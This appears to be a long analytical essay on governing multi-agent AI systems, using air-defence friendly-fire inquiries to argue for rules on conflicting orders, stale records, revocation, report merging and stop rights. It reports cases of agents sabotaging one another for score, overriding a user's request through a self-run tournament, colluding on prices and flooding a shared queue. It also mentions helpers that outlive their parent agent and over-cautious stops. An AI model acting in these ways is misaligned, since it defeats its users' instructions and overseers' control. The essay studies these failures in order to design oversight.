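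Letting the agents keep reversing each other is worse than either choice. If this goes on for half an hour and the server is online half the time, the company loses $3,000 in orders. If an intruder needs only a few minutes to do the damage, the company also bears the full $30,000 expected loss.

The calculation overstates the benefit of holding if the person makes mistakes. If the person recognises only a fraction q of real intrusions, holding is better only when cT is less than pqL. If q is one half, the thresholds double to 4 and 64 percent. If the person approves almost every request, the company gains very little from waiting.

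A rule that tells agents to hold should also name the state to hold in, choosing the one that is cheaper to wait in, which will often be the one that people can reverse. If the dispute begins before the security agent has isolated the server, "do nothing until somebody decides" leaves it connected. At a 10 percent chance of an intruder, leaving it connected for half an hour has an expected cost of $30,000, compared with $6,000 for isolating it. Some conflicts have no suitable state to wait in. The aircraft over Überlingen could not stop in the air, and their existing courses had put them in danger, so they needed a rule fixed in advance.

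The agents should not supply p and c for their own dispute, because the security agent could win by reporting a higher p and the reliability agent by reporting a higher c. The company can instead estimate p from the share of similar alarms that turned out to be real, and c from its sales records.

However long a hold has lasted, the system should reconnect the server only if the rest of the wait is likely to cost more than pL. The orders already lost are gone either way, so they shouldn't affect the decision. If the first person doesn't answer, the system should call another.

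### Contradictory orders from people

The order server has one owner, who can write a rule for it. In Anthropic's experiment, each agent had instructions from a user that contradicted the other agents' instructions. The agents had to decide whose instructions to follow or leave that decision to someone else.

There is a case for letting the agents decide. People are slow to answer, and referring every small clash to them would soon overload them. Even a self-serving tournament does less damage than sabotage, and the tournament also produced useful information about how the program runs in each language.

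The weakness of this case is that the agents had no authority over the matter they settled. The TypeScript agent's user had asked for a migration to TypeScript. The agent could report that this was impossible, but its order did not allow it to negotiate the request away. *The Agents Called a Truce* describes this as a successful truce but a failed delegation, because the right to judge whether the work was done had passed from the users to the agents. The measure that decided the outcome may also have left out what the users cared about. For example, a team might want its program in Go because its engineers know Go, which a speed test would not measure.

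A workable rule is that agents may settle a conflict themselves if every order can still be carried out afterward. For example, if two agents want to edit the same file, they can agree who goes first, and both users get what they asked for. If a settlement would make someone's order fail, the agents should stop and refer the conflict to a person with authority over all the users involved. Where the users belong to different companies, the users decide themselves or follow whatever contract they have signed.

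Waiting would have done little harm in the migration, because the Python program could have stayed in service. The agents could have left it alone, built their three versions separately, and sent a human the test results with a note about the conflict. The tournament would then have given that person evidence for a decision. People can also approve such a contest beforehand, for instance by announcing that the fastest version will replace the original. The agents would then be applying a rule made by somebody with authority.

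Some conflicts are too urgent for an agent to ask anyone which instruction to follow. The Tupolev's crew had contradictory instructions and only 36 seconds between the TCAS command and the collision. People have to set the precedence for such conflicts beforehand. If they haven't, the agent should take the step that is easiest to reverse and report it immediately.

If two agents always stopped when their orders contradicted each other, anyone could block a piece of work by sending a second agent an opposite order. The system therefore has to check that both orders came from people entitled to give them before treating them as a conflict. If only one did, the agent with the valid order can carry on.

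Agents may also fail to recognise that they are in conflict, as the three Claude copies did when they mistook each other for saboteurs. *The Agents Called a Truce* recommends that the surrounding system halt the work and return the decision to humans when agents repeatedly overwrite each other or receive conflicting instructions. A program can detect repeated overwriting from a log. For example, if two agents have each undone the other's change twice within an hour, the program could freeze the disputed item in its safer state and tell both users why.

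## Acting on a wrong shared picture, and stopping in time

Agents base their actions on a shared picture, the common record of where everyone is and what they are doing. Rules about who may act also depend on this record. For example, the cost agent may power off a machine listed as idle, and the reliability agent needs consent to reconnect one listed as isolated. If the picture is wrong, an agent can have the proper authority, follow every rule and still do serious damage. Air defence crews have done this several times, and the inquiries explain how the wrong entries came about.

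### A Tornado labelled as a missile

On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq War, a British Tornado jet was returning to its base in Kuwait. A nearby American Patriot missile battery was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. As the Tornado began its descent, the battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, coming straight at the battery. The battery's crew fired in self-defence and killed both men aboard the jet. *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the British Ministry of Defence's summary of the Royal Air Force inquiry, reports that the battery's crew had complied with their rules of engagement.

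The inquiry found eight contributory factors. One was that the computer's criteria for identifying such missiles were very broad, because they covered the many types available worldwide. A descending Tornado met these criteria. The inquiry thought the criteria should have covered only the threat from Iraq.

The Tornado also failed to identify itself. Coalition aircraft carried equipment that replied automatically to a coded signal from the ground. The ground crew had checked the Tornado's equipment before the engines were started, but there is no firm evidence that it replied to any signal during the mission. The most likely cause was a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning. The aircrew could follow the procedures for failed identification equipment only if they knew it had failed.

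The battery could have tried a second, unencrypted type of signal that all coalition aircraft used, but nobody had loaded the codes. The inquiry counted this as another contributory factor. But if the power failure had disabled all of the Tornado's identification equipment, the codes would have made no difference.

The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry thought a wider view of the airspace would have made them more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with broken equipment. They had about one minute to decide, and they had been trained to engage early and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

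A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed Patriot's performance throughout the war. The batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none did any damage. Fox News reported that the batteries also shot down two coalition jets, one British and one American, killing three airmen. In a third incident, the crew of an American aircraft mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it.

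The Defense Science Board found that the encrypted identification system had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Different air defence systems also lacked the links needed to share data and match up their targets, although people tended to assume that they did both, so a battery could be "very much alone". The board also criticised the largely automatic operating procedure, which suited heavy missile attacks better than a war with few missiles and a great many friendly flights.

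The board recommended giving operators more control. This helps if the operator has information that the computer lacks. But the crew that shot down the Tornado decided to fire themselves, with a minute to think and the wrong symbol on their screen. This suggests that a company gains little from having a person approve an agent's action if that person sees only the record that misled the agent.

### Why rare threats produce false labels

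Suppose an air defence system tracks 10,000 friendly aircraft and 10 hostile missiles. If it labels all 10 missiles as hostile but also mislabels 1 in 1,000 friendly aircraft as hostile, then 10 of its 20 "hostile" labels are wrong.

In general, if there are F friendly tracks, H hostile ones that the system always detects, and an error rate of e for friendly tracks, the share of "hostile" labels that are wrong is eF/(eF + H):

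| Friendly tracks | Hostile tracks | Error rate | False labels | Share of "hostile" labels that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 9% |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 1% |
| 41,000 | 9 | 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 82% |

The third row resembles the heavy attack that would justify Patriot's automatic procedure. The last row uses the Defense Science Board's figures for coalition flights and ballistic missiles in Iraq. At the same error rate, operators could reasonably trust the label during the heavy attack but not in Iraq.

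Patriot's real error rate was much lower than 1 in 1,000. The batteries shot down two friendly jets in 41,000 flights, or one in 20,500. Because one flight could pass many batteries, the board put the number of possible observations of friendly aircraft in the millions. But two of the eleven targets in these figures, or 18 percent, were friendly jets. The other nine were missiles.

A second check can greatly reduce false labels if it fails independently of the first. If each check wrongly labels 1 in 1,000 friendly aircraft and the system requires both to agree, it will mislabel about one in a million. But if half of each check's errors come from a shared cause, such as a power failure in the aircraft, both checks will still mislabel at least 1 in 2,000 friendly aircraft. In the first example, that is 5 false labels and 10 correct ones, so a third of the labels are wrong.

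Another approach is to reduce the number of friendly aircraft that come under suspicion. The board recommended safe return corridors. The Tornado had followed the published route back to its base, but the planners had not considered where the Patriot batteries were.

For the order server, this calculation gives p, the chance that the security agent's alarm signals a real intruder. If the agent examines 10,000 ordinary sessions and 10 intrusions with the error rates of the first row, p is 50 percent. With only one intrusion, p falls to 1/11, or 9 percent. With the costs used earlier, keeping the server offline for eight hours until a person could decide was worthwhile only if p was above 32 percent. The same alarm can therefore justify isolating the server for eight hours during a wave of attacks but not in a quiet month.

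### Friendly jets marked "unknown"

The cruiser USS Gettysburg was protecting an American aircraft carrier in the Red Sea on 22 December 2024 when it fired two missiles at the carrier's own jets. The crew of the first jet ejected before the missile hit. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind another jet. The ship had also targeted a third jet but did not fire, according to Air Force Times' account of the Navy's investigation.

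The carrier's aircraft had attacked Houthi forces in Yemen that evening, and the Houthis responded sooner than expected with drones and missiles. An American official told reporters that the carrier's strike group shot down two cruise missiles and two drones, according to The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*.

Link 16, the data network that ships and jets use to share their positions, had been unreliable for weeks and was down for about three hours that evening. A briefing on the air defence plan had not reached every unit, and the air and missile defence commander had not fully approved it. When the carrier reassigned some of its strike jets to defend against drones, the cruiser's captain was surprised enough to call his superiors.

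The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the ship's identification system was also failing intermittently and sometimes displayed old data. The operators on duty did not know about this. The Washington Times (2025) adds that they had taken over at a shift change while the jets were returning. The ship had reduced its radar coverage so a helicopter could land, and a radar aircraft overhead was also having problems.

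The cruiser's crew believed that all the friendly aircraft had landed. If that had been true, any unknown aircraft still in the air would probably have been hostile. The crew had marked the two returning jets as "unknown", which should have meant only that nobody had identified them, and the crew went on to identify the first jet as a cruise missile. The more dangerous error was therefore probably believing that the list of friendly aircraft was complete.

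The investigators found "multiple data points" available that should have shown the jets were friendly, and concluded that the captain's decision was wrong given everything he could have known. The Gettysburg had operated with the carrier's group on only 7 of the previous 45 days, which gave its crew little chance to learn how the group worked.

At 11.25 p.m. Greenwich time, the group's lawyer noticed friendly tracks where the screen had shown a missile. Then somebody called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." Air Force Times reports that the battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement. The cruiser fired both missiles within about a minute, so only a very quick order could have prevented the second shot. The delay did no further harm because the ship held fire on the third jet.

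Other people tried to stop the firing, but the crew ignored or did not hear their calls, according to The War Zone. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists a "lack of forceful backup on the cruiser" among the causes, which presumably means crew members did not challenge the mistake strongly enough.

A Navy officer told reporters that the identification fault was "across the board" and not confined to cruisers. This makes comparing pictures between ships less useful, because two ships with the same fault could show the same wrong picture.

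### Losses in 2026 with no published cause

Kuwaiti air defences also shot down three American F-15E fighters by mistake on the night of 1 March 2026, US Eastern time, during Iranian attacks with aircraft, missiles and drones. All six crew members ejected safely. Officials have said little about why it happened. CENTCOM's statement, *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), described the cause as under investigation. Valduga's *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (2026) reports that in September the Congressional Research Service listed the three jets as lost to friendly fire.

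An F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December "due to incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", according to a preliminary assessment published two days later by CENTCOM, the American command for the region. This was the military's first public explanation (Pitas and Lang, 2026, *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz*). The pilot is in good condition and a full investigation is under way. It is unclear whether anything hit the jet (Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*).

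These cases show that friendly fire remains a problem for modern forces, but not yet whether faulty equipment, poor coordination or something else caused it.

### Records that go out of date

Software agents can also act on a wrong picture, though the comparison with air defence is an inference. The simplest case is stale state, where an agent acts on a copy of the record that was correct when read but is now out of date. For example, the cost agent might read that the order server is idle, compare prices for five minutes, and then power the server off after customers have returned.

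A copy becomes unsafe sooner when the facts change more often. If changes arrive at random at an average rate of r per minute, the chance of at least one change during t minutes is 1 − e^(−rt). If the server's condition normally changes once every ten hours, the chance that it has changed in the five minutes since the agent copied it is under 1 percent. During an incident, when the condition might change every ten minutes, the chance is 39 percent. A fixed rule such as "read the record every five minutes" would therefore fail mostly during incidents, when mistakes are likely to do more harm.

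Refusing actions based on outdated data, as Cursor's system did with writes, catches recorded changes but not records that were wrong from the start, like the Patriot battery's label for the Tornado. Before an action that nobody can undo, the agent should also measure the current state directly. The cost agent could measure the server's traffic immediately before switching it off.

Each entry should also show when somebody last confirmed it and how. If the source stops reporting, the entry should change to "unknown" after a set time. The Gettysburg's operators might have been more cautious if their screens had shown that the identification data was old. A failed sensor should trigger an alert that lasts through shift changes, so that new operators don't have to rely on the previous shift to mention the failure.

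"Unknown" entries need a rule too. The reliability agent might treat any program missing from a list of approved programs as an intruder's, but that works only if the list is complete. If another team installed a program that morning and nobody has added it to the list, the agent will remove legitimate software, much as the cruiser's crew, believing the jets had already landed, fired at them.

### Authority withdrawn halfway through

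An agent can start an action with valid authority and lose that authority before it finishes. Revocation is easy while the agent is still planning. Once the agent has begun, the right response depends on what it is doing:

| Action under way | What to do when the authority ends |
|---|---|
| Deleting old logs | Stop at once and keep the logs that remain |
| Restoring the order database from a backup | Return to the old copy, or finish if that is impossible, because a half-restored database can't take orders |
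| Sending a payment | Nothing is left to stop once the bank has accepted it, so somebody must ask for the money back |

The company should decide in advance how agents respond to revocation during each kind of action. Stopping every task immediately could leave the database unusable, but revocation would be pointless if agents always finished their tasks.

An agent needs to recheck its authority during a long task. Suppose an agent is deleting 1,000 old customer accounts, and the company discovers that some of them are still in use. If the agent checks its authority before every batch of 100, it may delete up to 100 accounts after the company revokes that authority, compared with at most one if it checks before every account. At 50 milliseconds per check, checking before every account adds 50 seconds instead of half a second, which seems worthwhile to save up to 99 customer accounts.

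As with fencing tokens, the database should make the final check, in case the agent stalls between its own check and the deletion. If a network failure blocks the revocation, an expiring lease at least limits how long the agent can continue.

When an action can't be reversed, it helps if the agent does all the preparatory work, announces what it is about to do, and waits before the final step. For instance, an email system could hold each message for a minute. The wait is useful only if new information may arrive in that time. In the Tornado case it probably would have, because the jet's changing flight path would have corrected the label. But if the label had been right, the Patriot crew could have died because of the delay.

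An agent that loses its authority should also report which steps it has completed, or the next agent will start with a wrong picture of what has been done.

### Merging reports that disagree

Several agents often report on the same thing, and the system has to combine their reports into one record. The easiest method is last-writer-wins, in which each new report replaces the previous one. Suppose a security agent reports a possible intruder on the order server, and a second later a cost agent reports that the server is idle. The record now lists the server as idle, and the warning is gone even though no one decided it was wrong.

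*Ontology-Governed Epistemic Authorization in Heterogeneous LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Shan, Zhang and Liu, 2026) tests a more careful method. Three agents running different models read the same notice of a security flaw and fill in five fields, such as whether attackers are already exploiting it. Each field can hold an ordinary value or be marked "unknown" or "conflicting". A separate role combines the three reports, and only that role may write to the shared record. A program called a gate then decides whether the record supports an action, such as patching immediately.

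The gate works out what the company's policy would require for every possible value of the unresolved fields. If C(s) is the set of complete records consistent with the record s, and π(x) is the action the policy requires for a complete record x, the gate finds the set of actions π(x) for all x in C(s). It allows an action only if this set contains exactly one. Otherwise, it abstains and leaves the case to someone else.

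The same gate could work for the cost agent. Suppose the policy is to power off the order server only if there is no intruder and no traffic:

| Intruder | Traffic | Actions the policy might require | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown | Yes | Leave on | Leave on |
| Unknown | None | Leave on or power off | Abstain |
| No | Conflicting | Leave on or power off | Abstain |
| Yes | Conflicting | Leave on | Leave on |

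The gate doesn't always need every fact. In the first and last rows, one fact is unresolved, but the right action is the same either way.

In one of the study's cases, two agents reported that attackers had a confirmed way to exploit the flaw, and the third reported "unknown". A majority vote recorded "confirmed", and the gate authorised an immediate patch. The notice had been altered to make its evidence conflict, so the correct response was to abstain. When the writing role instead recorded any disagreement as "conflicting", the gate found three possible actions and abstained.

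Shan and colleagues compared five ways of producing the record from the same reports on 36 cases. In 12 cases the gate should have abstained, and in the other 24 it should have acted. Coverage is the share of those 24 in which it authorised some action:

| How the system produces the record | Wrongly acted, of 12 | Coverage | Correct overall, of 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use one chosen agent's report | 3 | 79% | 27 |
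| Majority vote on each field | 1 | 83% | 30 |
| Record every disagreement as "conflicting" | 0 | 71% | 29 |
| Last-writer-wins | 2 to 4 | 79 to 92% | 27 to 29 |
| Let a definite value override "unknown" | 6 | 88% | 26 |

The results for last-writer-wins depended only on the order the reports arrived in. In 7 of the 12 cases, at least one order led to an unjustified action, but none of the 12 went wrong in every order. A company could therefore test such a system, see it behave correctly, and get a different result from the same reports the next day.

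Although the last method in the table gives the same result in any order, it produced the most unjustified actions because one agent's definite answer overwrote another's uncertainty.

Preserving every disagreement avoided all unjustified actions but acted in only 17 of the 24 cases where action was appropriate, compared with 20 for the majority vote. The overall scores imply that the majority vote also chose the wrong action in one of those 20. It therefore made two wrong decisions to act and abstained unnecessarily four times, compared with no wrong decisions to act and seven unnecessary abstentions when disagreement was preserved. On these figures, preserving disagreement is better if a wrong action does more than one and a half times as much harm as an unnecessary referral. If a person spent ten minutes on each referral, the unnecessary referrals among 100 cases that the gate should have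 settled would take almost five hours, compared with under three hours with a majority vote.

The difference in safety between these two methods comes from one of the 12 cases, so it could easily be chance. But part of the result is proven: preserving disagreement never makes the gate less cautious. If one merging rule always keeps open every possibility that another does, then any action the policy requires across all the possibilities left by the first rule is also required across all those left by the second. The gate therefore never authorises an action under the first rule that it would not also authorise under the second.

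The labels do not improve results without a gate. On a separate set of 48 cases, a system that recorded "unknown" but had no gate did no better than one that always answered. With the gate, it handled every case correctly. In another test, restricting which roles could write to the record blocked all 72 unauthorised attempts.

Shan and colleagues recommend having a program carry out the policy instead of asking a model to apply it, citing a rise in correct actions from 24 to 100 percent. This recommendation goes further than their evidence, because the model that scored 24 percent had not seen the policy. When they gave the same model the full policy, it also chose correctly in all 120 runs. A program is still cheaper and more predictable, but the experiment mainly shows that a decision-maker needs to know the rules.

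The gate also depends on the truth appearing somewhere in the reports. If all three agents make the same mistake, their reports agree and the gate detects no conflict. An error by the single writer would also get through. The study uses the gate's own policy to define when abstaining is correct, so the results can't show whether that policy is sensible.

Abstaining must also be safe. The Gettysburg's unidentified track might have been a friendly jet or a cruise missile, which call for opposite actions, so a gate would have abstained. That would have saved the jets, but if the track had been a missile, the ship could have been lost. Where waiting is dangerous, the decision has to weigh how likely each possibility is, taking into account that real threats are rare.

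### Who may stop an action

Usually, only one agent at a time should have authority to act on the order server. By inference, many more should have the right to stop an action, because anyone may receive evidence that something is wrong, and because stopping is usually easier to reverse than acting. On the night of the Gettysburg incident, a lawyer and a caller on a voice circuit raised the alarm while the people in charge of firing still believed the missiles were real.

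Suppose one supervisor has a 30 percent chance of noticing that a planned action is a mistake. If five observers each have the same chance, notice independently, and can each stop the action, the chance that at least one catches the mistake is 1 − 0.7^5, or 83 percent. False alarms also rise. If each observer wrongly stops 2 percent of sound actions, the five together stop 1 − 0.98^5, or almost 10 percent.

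Whether the four extra observers are worthwhile depends on the stakes. Suppose 1 percent of planned actions are mistakes that would each cost $300,000. The extra observers catch another 53 percent of these mistakes, which saves about $1,600 per planned action, but they also wrongly stop another 7.6 percent of the sound actions. Letting them stop actions therefore saves money overall if each false stop costs less than about $21,000, which is equivalent to a delay of about an hour and three-quarters at the earlier figure of $200 a minute for lost orders. For reversible actions whose mistakes cost little, the same calculation would often favour fewer observers.

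The benefit shrinks if the observers are copies of one model and make the same mistakes, so the right to stop an action should extend to agents with different sources of information and to the people the action affects.

A right to stop also has to work in practice. Over northern Iraq in 1994, an officer on the radar aircraft had the authority to call off the fighters that attacked two friendly helicopters, but he did not use it. On the Gettysburg, the crew ignored or missed the calls to stop. Software can avoid that problem by sending the stop directly to the reference monitor, which can block the action even if the agent carrying it out ignores its messages. There was also confusion on the Gettysburg about what the ship was shooting at. A stop should name the action it applies to, because a general call to stop could also halt something that keeps people safe.

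### Stopping as a form of obstruction

An agent could abuse the right to stop other agents. Kanchi's agents sometimes sabotaged each other when their rewards depended on the difference between their scores. If they had an easy way to stop each other, they could do this without exceeding their authority. An attacker who took over one agent could also halt much of the company's work, and so could an over-cautious agent with no bad intent.

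Stopping can be dangerous too. If the reliability agent stops the security agent from isolating a server while an intruder is copying customer records, the intruder can keep copying them. The Gettysburg faced real missiles that night, so a mistaken order to cease fire could have let one through.

This is a good argument for limiting what a stop can do, but a weaker one for letting only a single supervisor call it, since that supervisor may be busy, mistaken or asleep. A stop could pause an action for ten minutes and immediately send the dispute to an arbiter. The agent that called the stop would have to give its evidence and could not stop the same action again without new evidence. It also should not gain anything from the pause. If two agents are competing for a slot, the paused agent should keep its place in the queue.

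The company also needs a limit on the total delay. If each of 45 agents could pause an action once for ten minutes, they could block it for seven and a half hours. With a limit of 30 minutes per action, further objections would go to the arbiter without extending the pause. If the arbiter had not answered when the 30 minutes ran out, the system would fall back on whichever state the company had judged less harmful to wait in.

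Some protective actions should continue even while other agents challenge them. During a suspected intrusion, the company might let other agents challenge the isolation of the server but not pause it, because leaving the server connected could do more harm than taking it offline. Powering the server off is harder to undo, so any agent that needs the evidence in the server's memory should be able to pause the shutdown.

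The company could log stops to identify agents that use them badly. An agent whose stops the arbiter nearly always overturns could lose the right to pause actions and keep only the right to raise an alarm. The company should be careful about penalising single mistakes, though, because an agent that expects a penalty for every false alarm may stay silent when it is right. The number of stops is also a poor measure by itself. If real mistakes are rare, most of even a good observer's stops will be wrong, for the same reason that half of the "hostile" labels were wrong in the example with 10,000 friendly aircraft.

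## Where AI agents differ from military units

Armed forces wrote their rules for units that take months to train, keep the same name from week to week, and have a commander who can lose his post. A company can start 30 copies of an agent in a minute and delete them an hour later. The comparison is weaker in four respects: copies of one model tend to make similar choices, a chain of command may be less useful for agents than for soldiers, software can enforce limits that an army can only order soldiers to obey, and agents from different companies may have no common superior.

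### Copies that choose alike

In an early version of its game-building experiment, Anthropic started 30 agents at the same time, all running the same model. Eighteen of them each created a git branch (a separate line of work on the shared code) named "mvp-game-loop". The chance that two agents picked at random both chose that name is (18 × 17)/(30 × 29), or 35 percent.

The agents also made similar choices when they had far more freedom. In several runs of a writing workshop with no set subject, more than one agent titled its first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked a swarm to build something impressive, over half of the agents built either a ray tracer, which draws images by following rays of light, or a compiler that can compile itself. Although the agents could talk to each other, those with similar projects ran into similar failures.

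Similar choices do more harm when agents share something scarce. Anthropic asked agents to manage job queues on a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents wrote background programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. Asking more often helps an agent only if the others don't do the same. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

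The standard remedy for this in computer networks is for each sender to wait a random time after a refusal and to double the average wait after each further refusal. Agents should use a random number generator to set the wait, because copies of a model that "pick a number" themselves may pick the same one. Anthropic suggests a forum where agents can agree on rules, but says the forum's success would depend on the agents' instructions and on how cooperative the model is.

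Correlated choices also change the arithmetic of a shared duty. If agents that each act with probability 0.4 always choose alike, all of them act 40 percent of the time and nobody acts the other 60 percent, however many there are. Real agents are probably somewhere between this and full independence. Suppose that in a share c of cases all the agents make one common choice, and that they otherwise decide independently. The chance that nobody acts is then c(1 − p) + (1 − c)(1 − p)^n, which gives these results for p = 0.4:

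| Share of cases with a common choice | Nobody acts, 5 agents | Nobody acts, 45 agents | Exactly one acts, 5 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | Almost 0% | 26% |
| Half | 34% | 30% | 13% |
| All | 60% | 60% | 0% |

In the middle row, 40 extra agents reduce the chance of a gap by only 4 percentage points, so a company can't rely on adding copies to cover a neglected task. It would do better to name one owner and choose a backup that runs a different model.

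Using a different model helps less than one might hope. Gradient Institute cites a comparison of more than 350 language models in which two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. On a question with four options, two independent wrong guesses would match only a third of the time.

Making the same choices can also help agents coordinate. The simulated robots that Sinishaw and colleagues tested often agreed on who should take a goal without negotiating, because they were copies reasoning from the same facts. This helped only when the model agreed reliably. Teams running either of the two Llama models took longer on average than a simple greedy rule that used no language model and averaged 16.11 steps. Silent agreement can also harm outsiders. In Anthropic's pricing experiment, the agents lost every direct channel but kept colluding by matching each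 other's prices to the penny on a public listings board.

Soldiers are not independent either. Armies use doctrine to make units predictable to their neighbours, and none of the four crew members who might have warned the fighters over northern Iraq did so. But two crews with the same training still differ in experience, tiredness and temperament, while two copies of an agent with the same instructions may be almost identical. Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more than those in its experiments, because they will have different histories and run on different models. The danger is greatest when a company starts many identical agents in response to one event, such as an outage.

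### Does a chain of command help?

In Anthropic's game-building swarms of 10 to 80 agents, naming a CEO made little difference. Prescribing teams, such as core programming, artistic direction and play testing, didn't help much either.

The choice of model made more difference. As swarms grew, the share of proposed changes that reached the main code fell, steeply for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Anthropic also measured how much agents worked in each other's files. For each agent, it averaged the share of each file that other agents had written, giving more weight to files in which the agent had written more. An agent that wrote 90 percent of one file and 10 percent of another would score 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview scored low because their agents kept to their own files. Sonnet 5 was the only model whose agents shared files and still merged most of their changes.

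In effect, the Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents divided the work among themselves without a commander. But Anthropic made one agent the CEO through the agents' instructions, so the result may not apply to a CEO whose decisions the software enforces.

There is better evidence for settling the division of work beforehand. Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, gave teams of up to five agents sets of 20 small programming tasks. In one experiment, each agent received its tasks in advance. In the other, agents chose tasks themselves while exchanging messages. The medians were:

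| Measure | Tasks assigned in advance | Agents chose their own |
|---|---|---|
| Speed compared with one agent | 1.36 times | 0.88 times |
| Failed tests | 4 | 19 |
| Gap between the slowest agent and the average in each round | 2.64 seconds | 1.42 seconds |

Teams that chose their own tasks were typically slower than a single agent. Agents edited the same file at once, replaced files that a teammate had finished, and started tasks before the work they depended on was ready. As these teams grew, they used more tokens without getting faster. Their advantage was that a quick agent could pick up work that a slow one hadn't reached.

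No command structure can speed up work that has to happen in sequence. By Amdahl's law, if a fraction p of the work can run in parallel, s agents can finish at most 1/((1 − p) + p/s) times as fast as one. Five agents can finish at most 3.6 times as fast as one when 90 percent of the work is parallel, but only 1.2 times as fast when 20 percent is.

Mieczkowski and colleagues describe the teams with assigned tasks as centralised, but no agent led them. The experimenters had a complete list of tasks and dependencies and divided the tasks themselves. The result therefore shows the value of a good plan, but doesn't account for the time an agent would spend or the mistakes it would make in producing one.

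Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Hierarchy Help?*, put agents in charge of assigning the work. Their simulated factory had one plant agent, five area agents and twelve cell agents that ran the machines. They kept the factory the same and changed only who could decide what. In the centralised arrangement, the plant agent picked a cell for each job. In the hierarchical one, it picked an area, and that area's agent picked the cell. A third arrangement let cells bid for jobs and refuse them. The fourth, which they call holonic, also let cells refuse, and area agents tried to find another cell before going back to the plant. These are averages over three models and two software frameworks:

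| Arrangement | Jobs finished, of 10 | Total lateness of finished jobs | Breaches of limits | Messages | Runs that stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centralised | 9.8 | 250 | 32 | 118 | 3% |
| Hierarchical | 8.9 | 141 | 52 | 112 | 19% |
| Bidding | 9.5 | 148 | 55 | 319 | 9% |
| Holonic | 5.2 | 68 | 24 | 93 | 68% |

Adding a middle layer cut lateness by 44 percent, but more runs got stuck and the factory exceeded limits on things like energy more often. Bidding was about as punctual and finished more jobs, but it needed nearly three times as many messages. The holonic arrangement scored well on punctuality and staying within limits mainly because it finished so few jobs.

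The holonic arrangement is also the closest to an army that encourages local initiative. It finished 9 jobs out of 10 with Gemini 3 Flash, but only about 3 with GPT-5.4 and Qwen-3.5. Its success therefore depended heavily on the model, although Wang and colleagues conclude that structure usually matters more. An army can give junior officers more freedom as they prove themselves, and a company should probably test a model's judgement in the same way before letting its agents refuse or reroute work.

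Other studies disagree about hierarchy. *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (2026) argues that self-organising agents outperform designed structures, based on about 20,810 tasks and groups of 4 to 256 agents. It used AI judges, which may reward a varied set of ideas, whereas Mieczkowski and colleagues ran tests on code, which fails when two programs overwrite each other. *Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) varied the size of the delegated tasks and the share given to a decentralised group. Some kinds of task had a clearly better setting, others hardly responded, and no setting was best for all of them.

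A headquarters also has the advantage of bringing scattered facts together. Anthropic gave groups of four agents choices such as whom to hire. The facts all four knew favoured the wrong option, and facts known to only one agent each favoured the right one. Groups running Mythos 5 voted for the right option in about 85 percent of cases, and groups running other models in 17 to 36 percent. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. This supports sending every report to one place before a decision. It doesn't show that an agent in command would do as well, because its subordinates might leave the decisive fact out of their reports.

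Together, these results favour a clear division of work over a chain of command. A superior seems worth adding when someone has to revise that division as the work changes and the superior can reassign tasks.

### Enforceable limits and temporary identities

No army can check every shot in advance, so a line on a map works only if gun crews read it correctly and obey it. Software can send every action through a reference monitor, which blocks a forbidden action even if the agent has misunderstood the rule. A company can also change a rule in one place and have it apply to every agent's next action, whereas a headquarters has to confirm that each unit received the new line. In this respect, military rules should work better for agents than for soldiers, provided that no action can bypass the monitor and the monitor's record of who owns what is correct.

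The same flexibility creates a problem that armies do not have. Anthropic points out that "an agent can be forked or repurposed at will". Forking means copying an agent mid-task, together with everything it knows. An artillery battery can't be copied, so military rules don't specify which copy would inherit the right to fire.

Suppose the reliability agent holds the lease on the order server with token 33, and an engineer forks the agent to speed up a repair. Both copies now hold token 33. A fencing token blocks only outdated holders, so the server would accept commands from both copies. The lock service therefore has to tie each lease to one running copy and make the other request its own. Gradient Institute similarly recommends identities that distinguish individual running agents, not just types of agent or models.

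Copying also weakens any limit set per agent. If each agent may delete 100 accounts an hour, an agent and 49 copies of itself can together delete 5,000. If each agent may pause another's action once, a person with 100 agents has 100 pauses. According to Gradient Institute, security researchers could find only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for agents, or about 88 agents per person. Many of these agents may be legitimate, but a vote among them would be a poor measure of how many people agree. Setting limits and counting votes by owner is safer.

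Helpers can also keep running after the agent that started them has stopped. Gradient Institute recommends that shutting down an agent also shut down its helpers, that every agent have a maximum lifetime, and that the platform cap the number of agents. Without a cap, one agent would become 2,047 after ten generations if every agent started two helpers.

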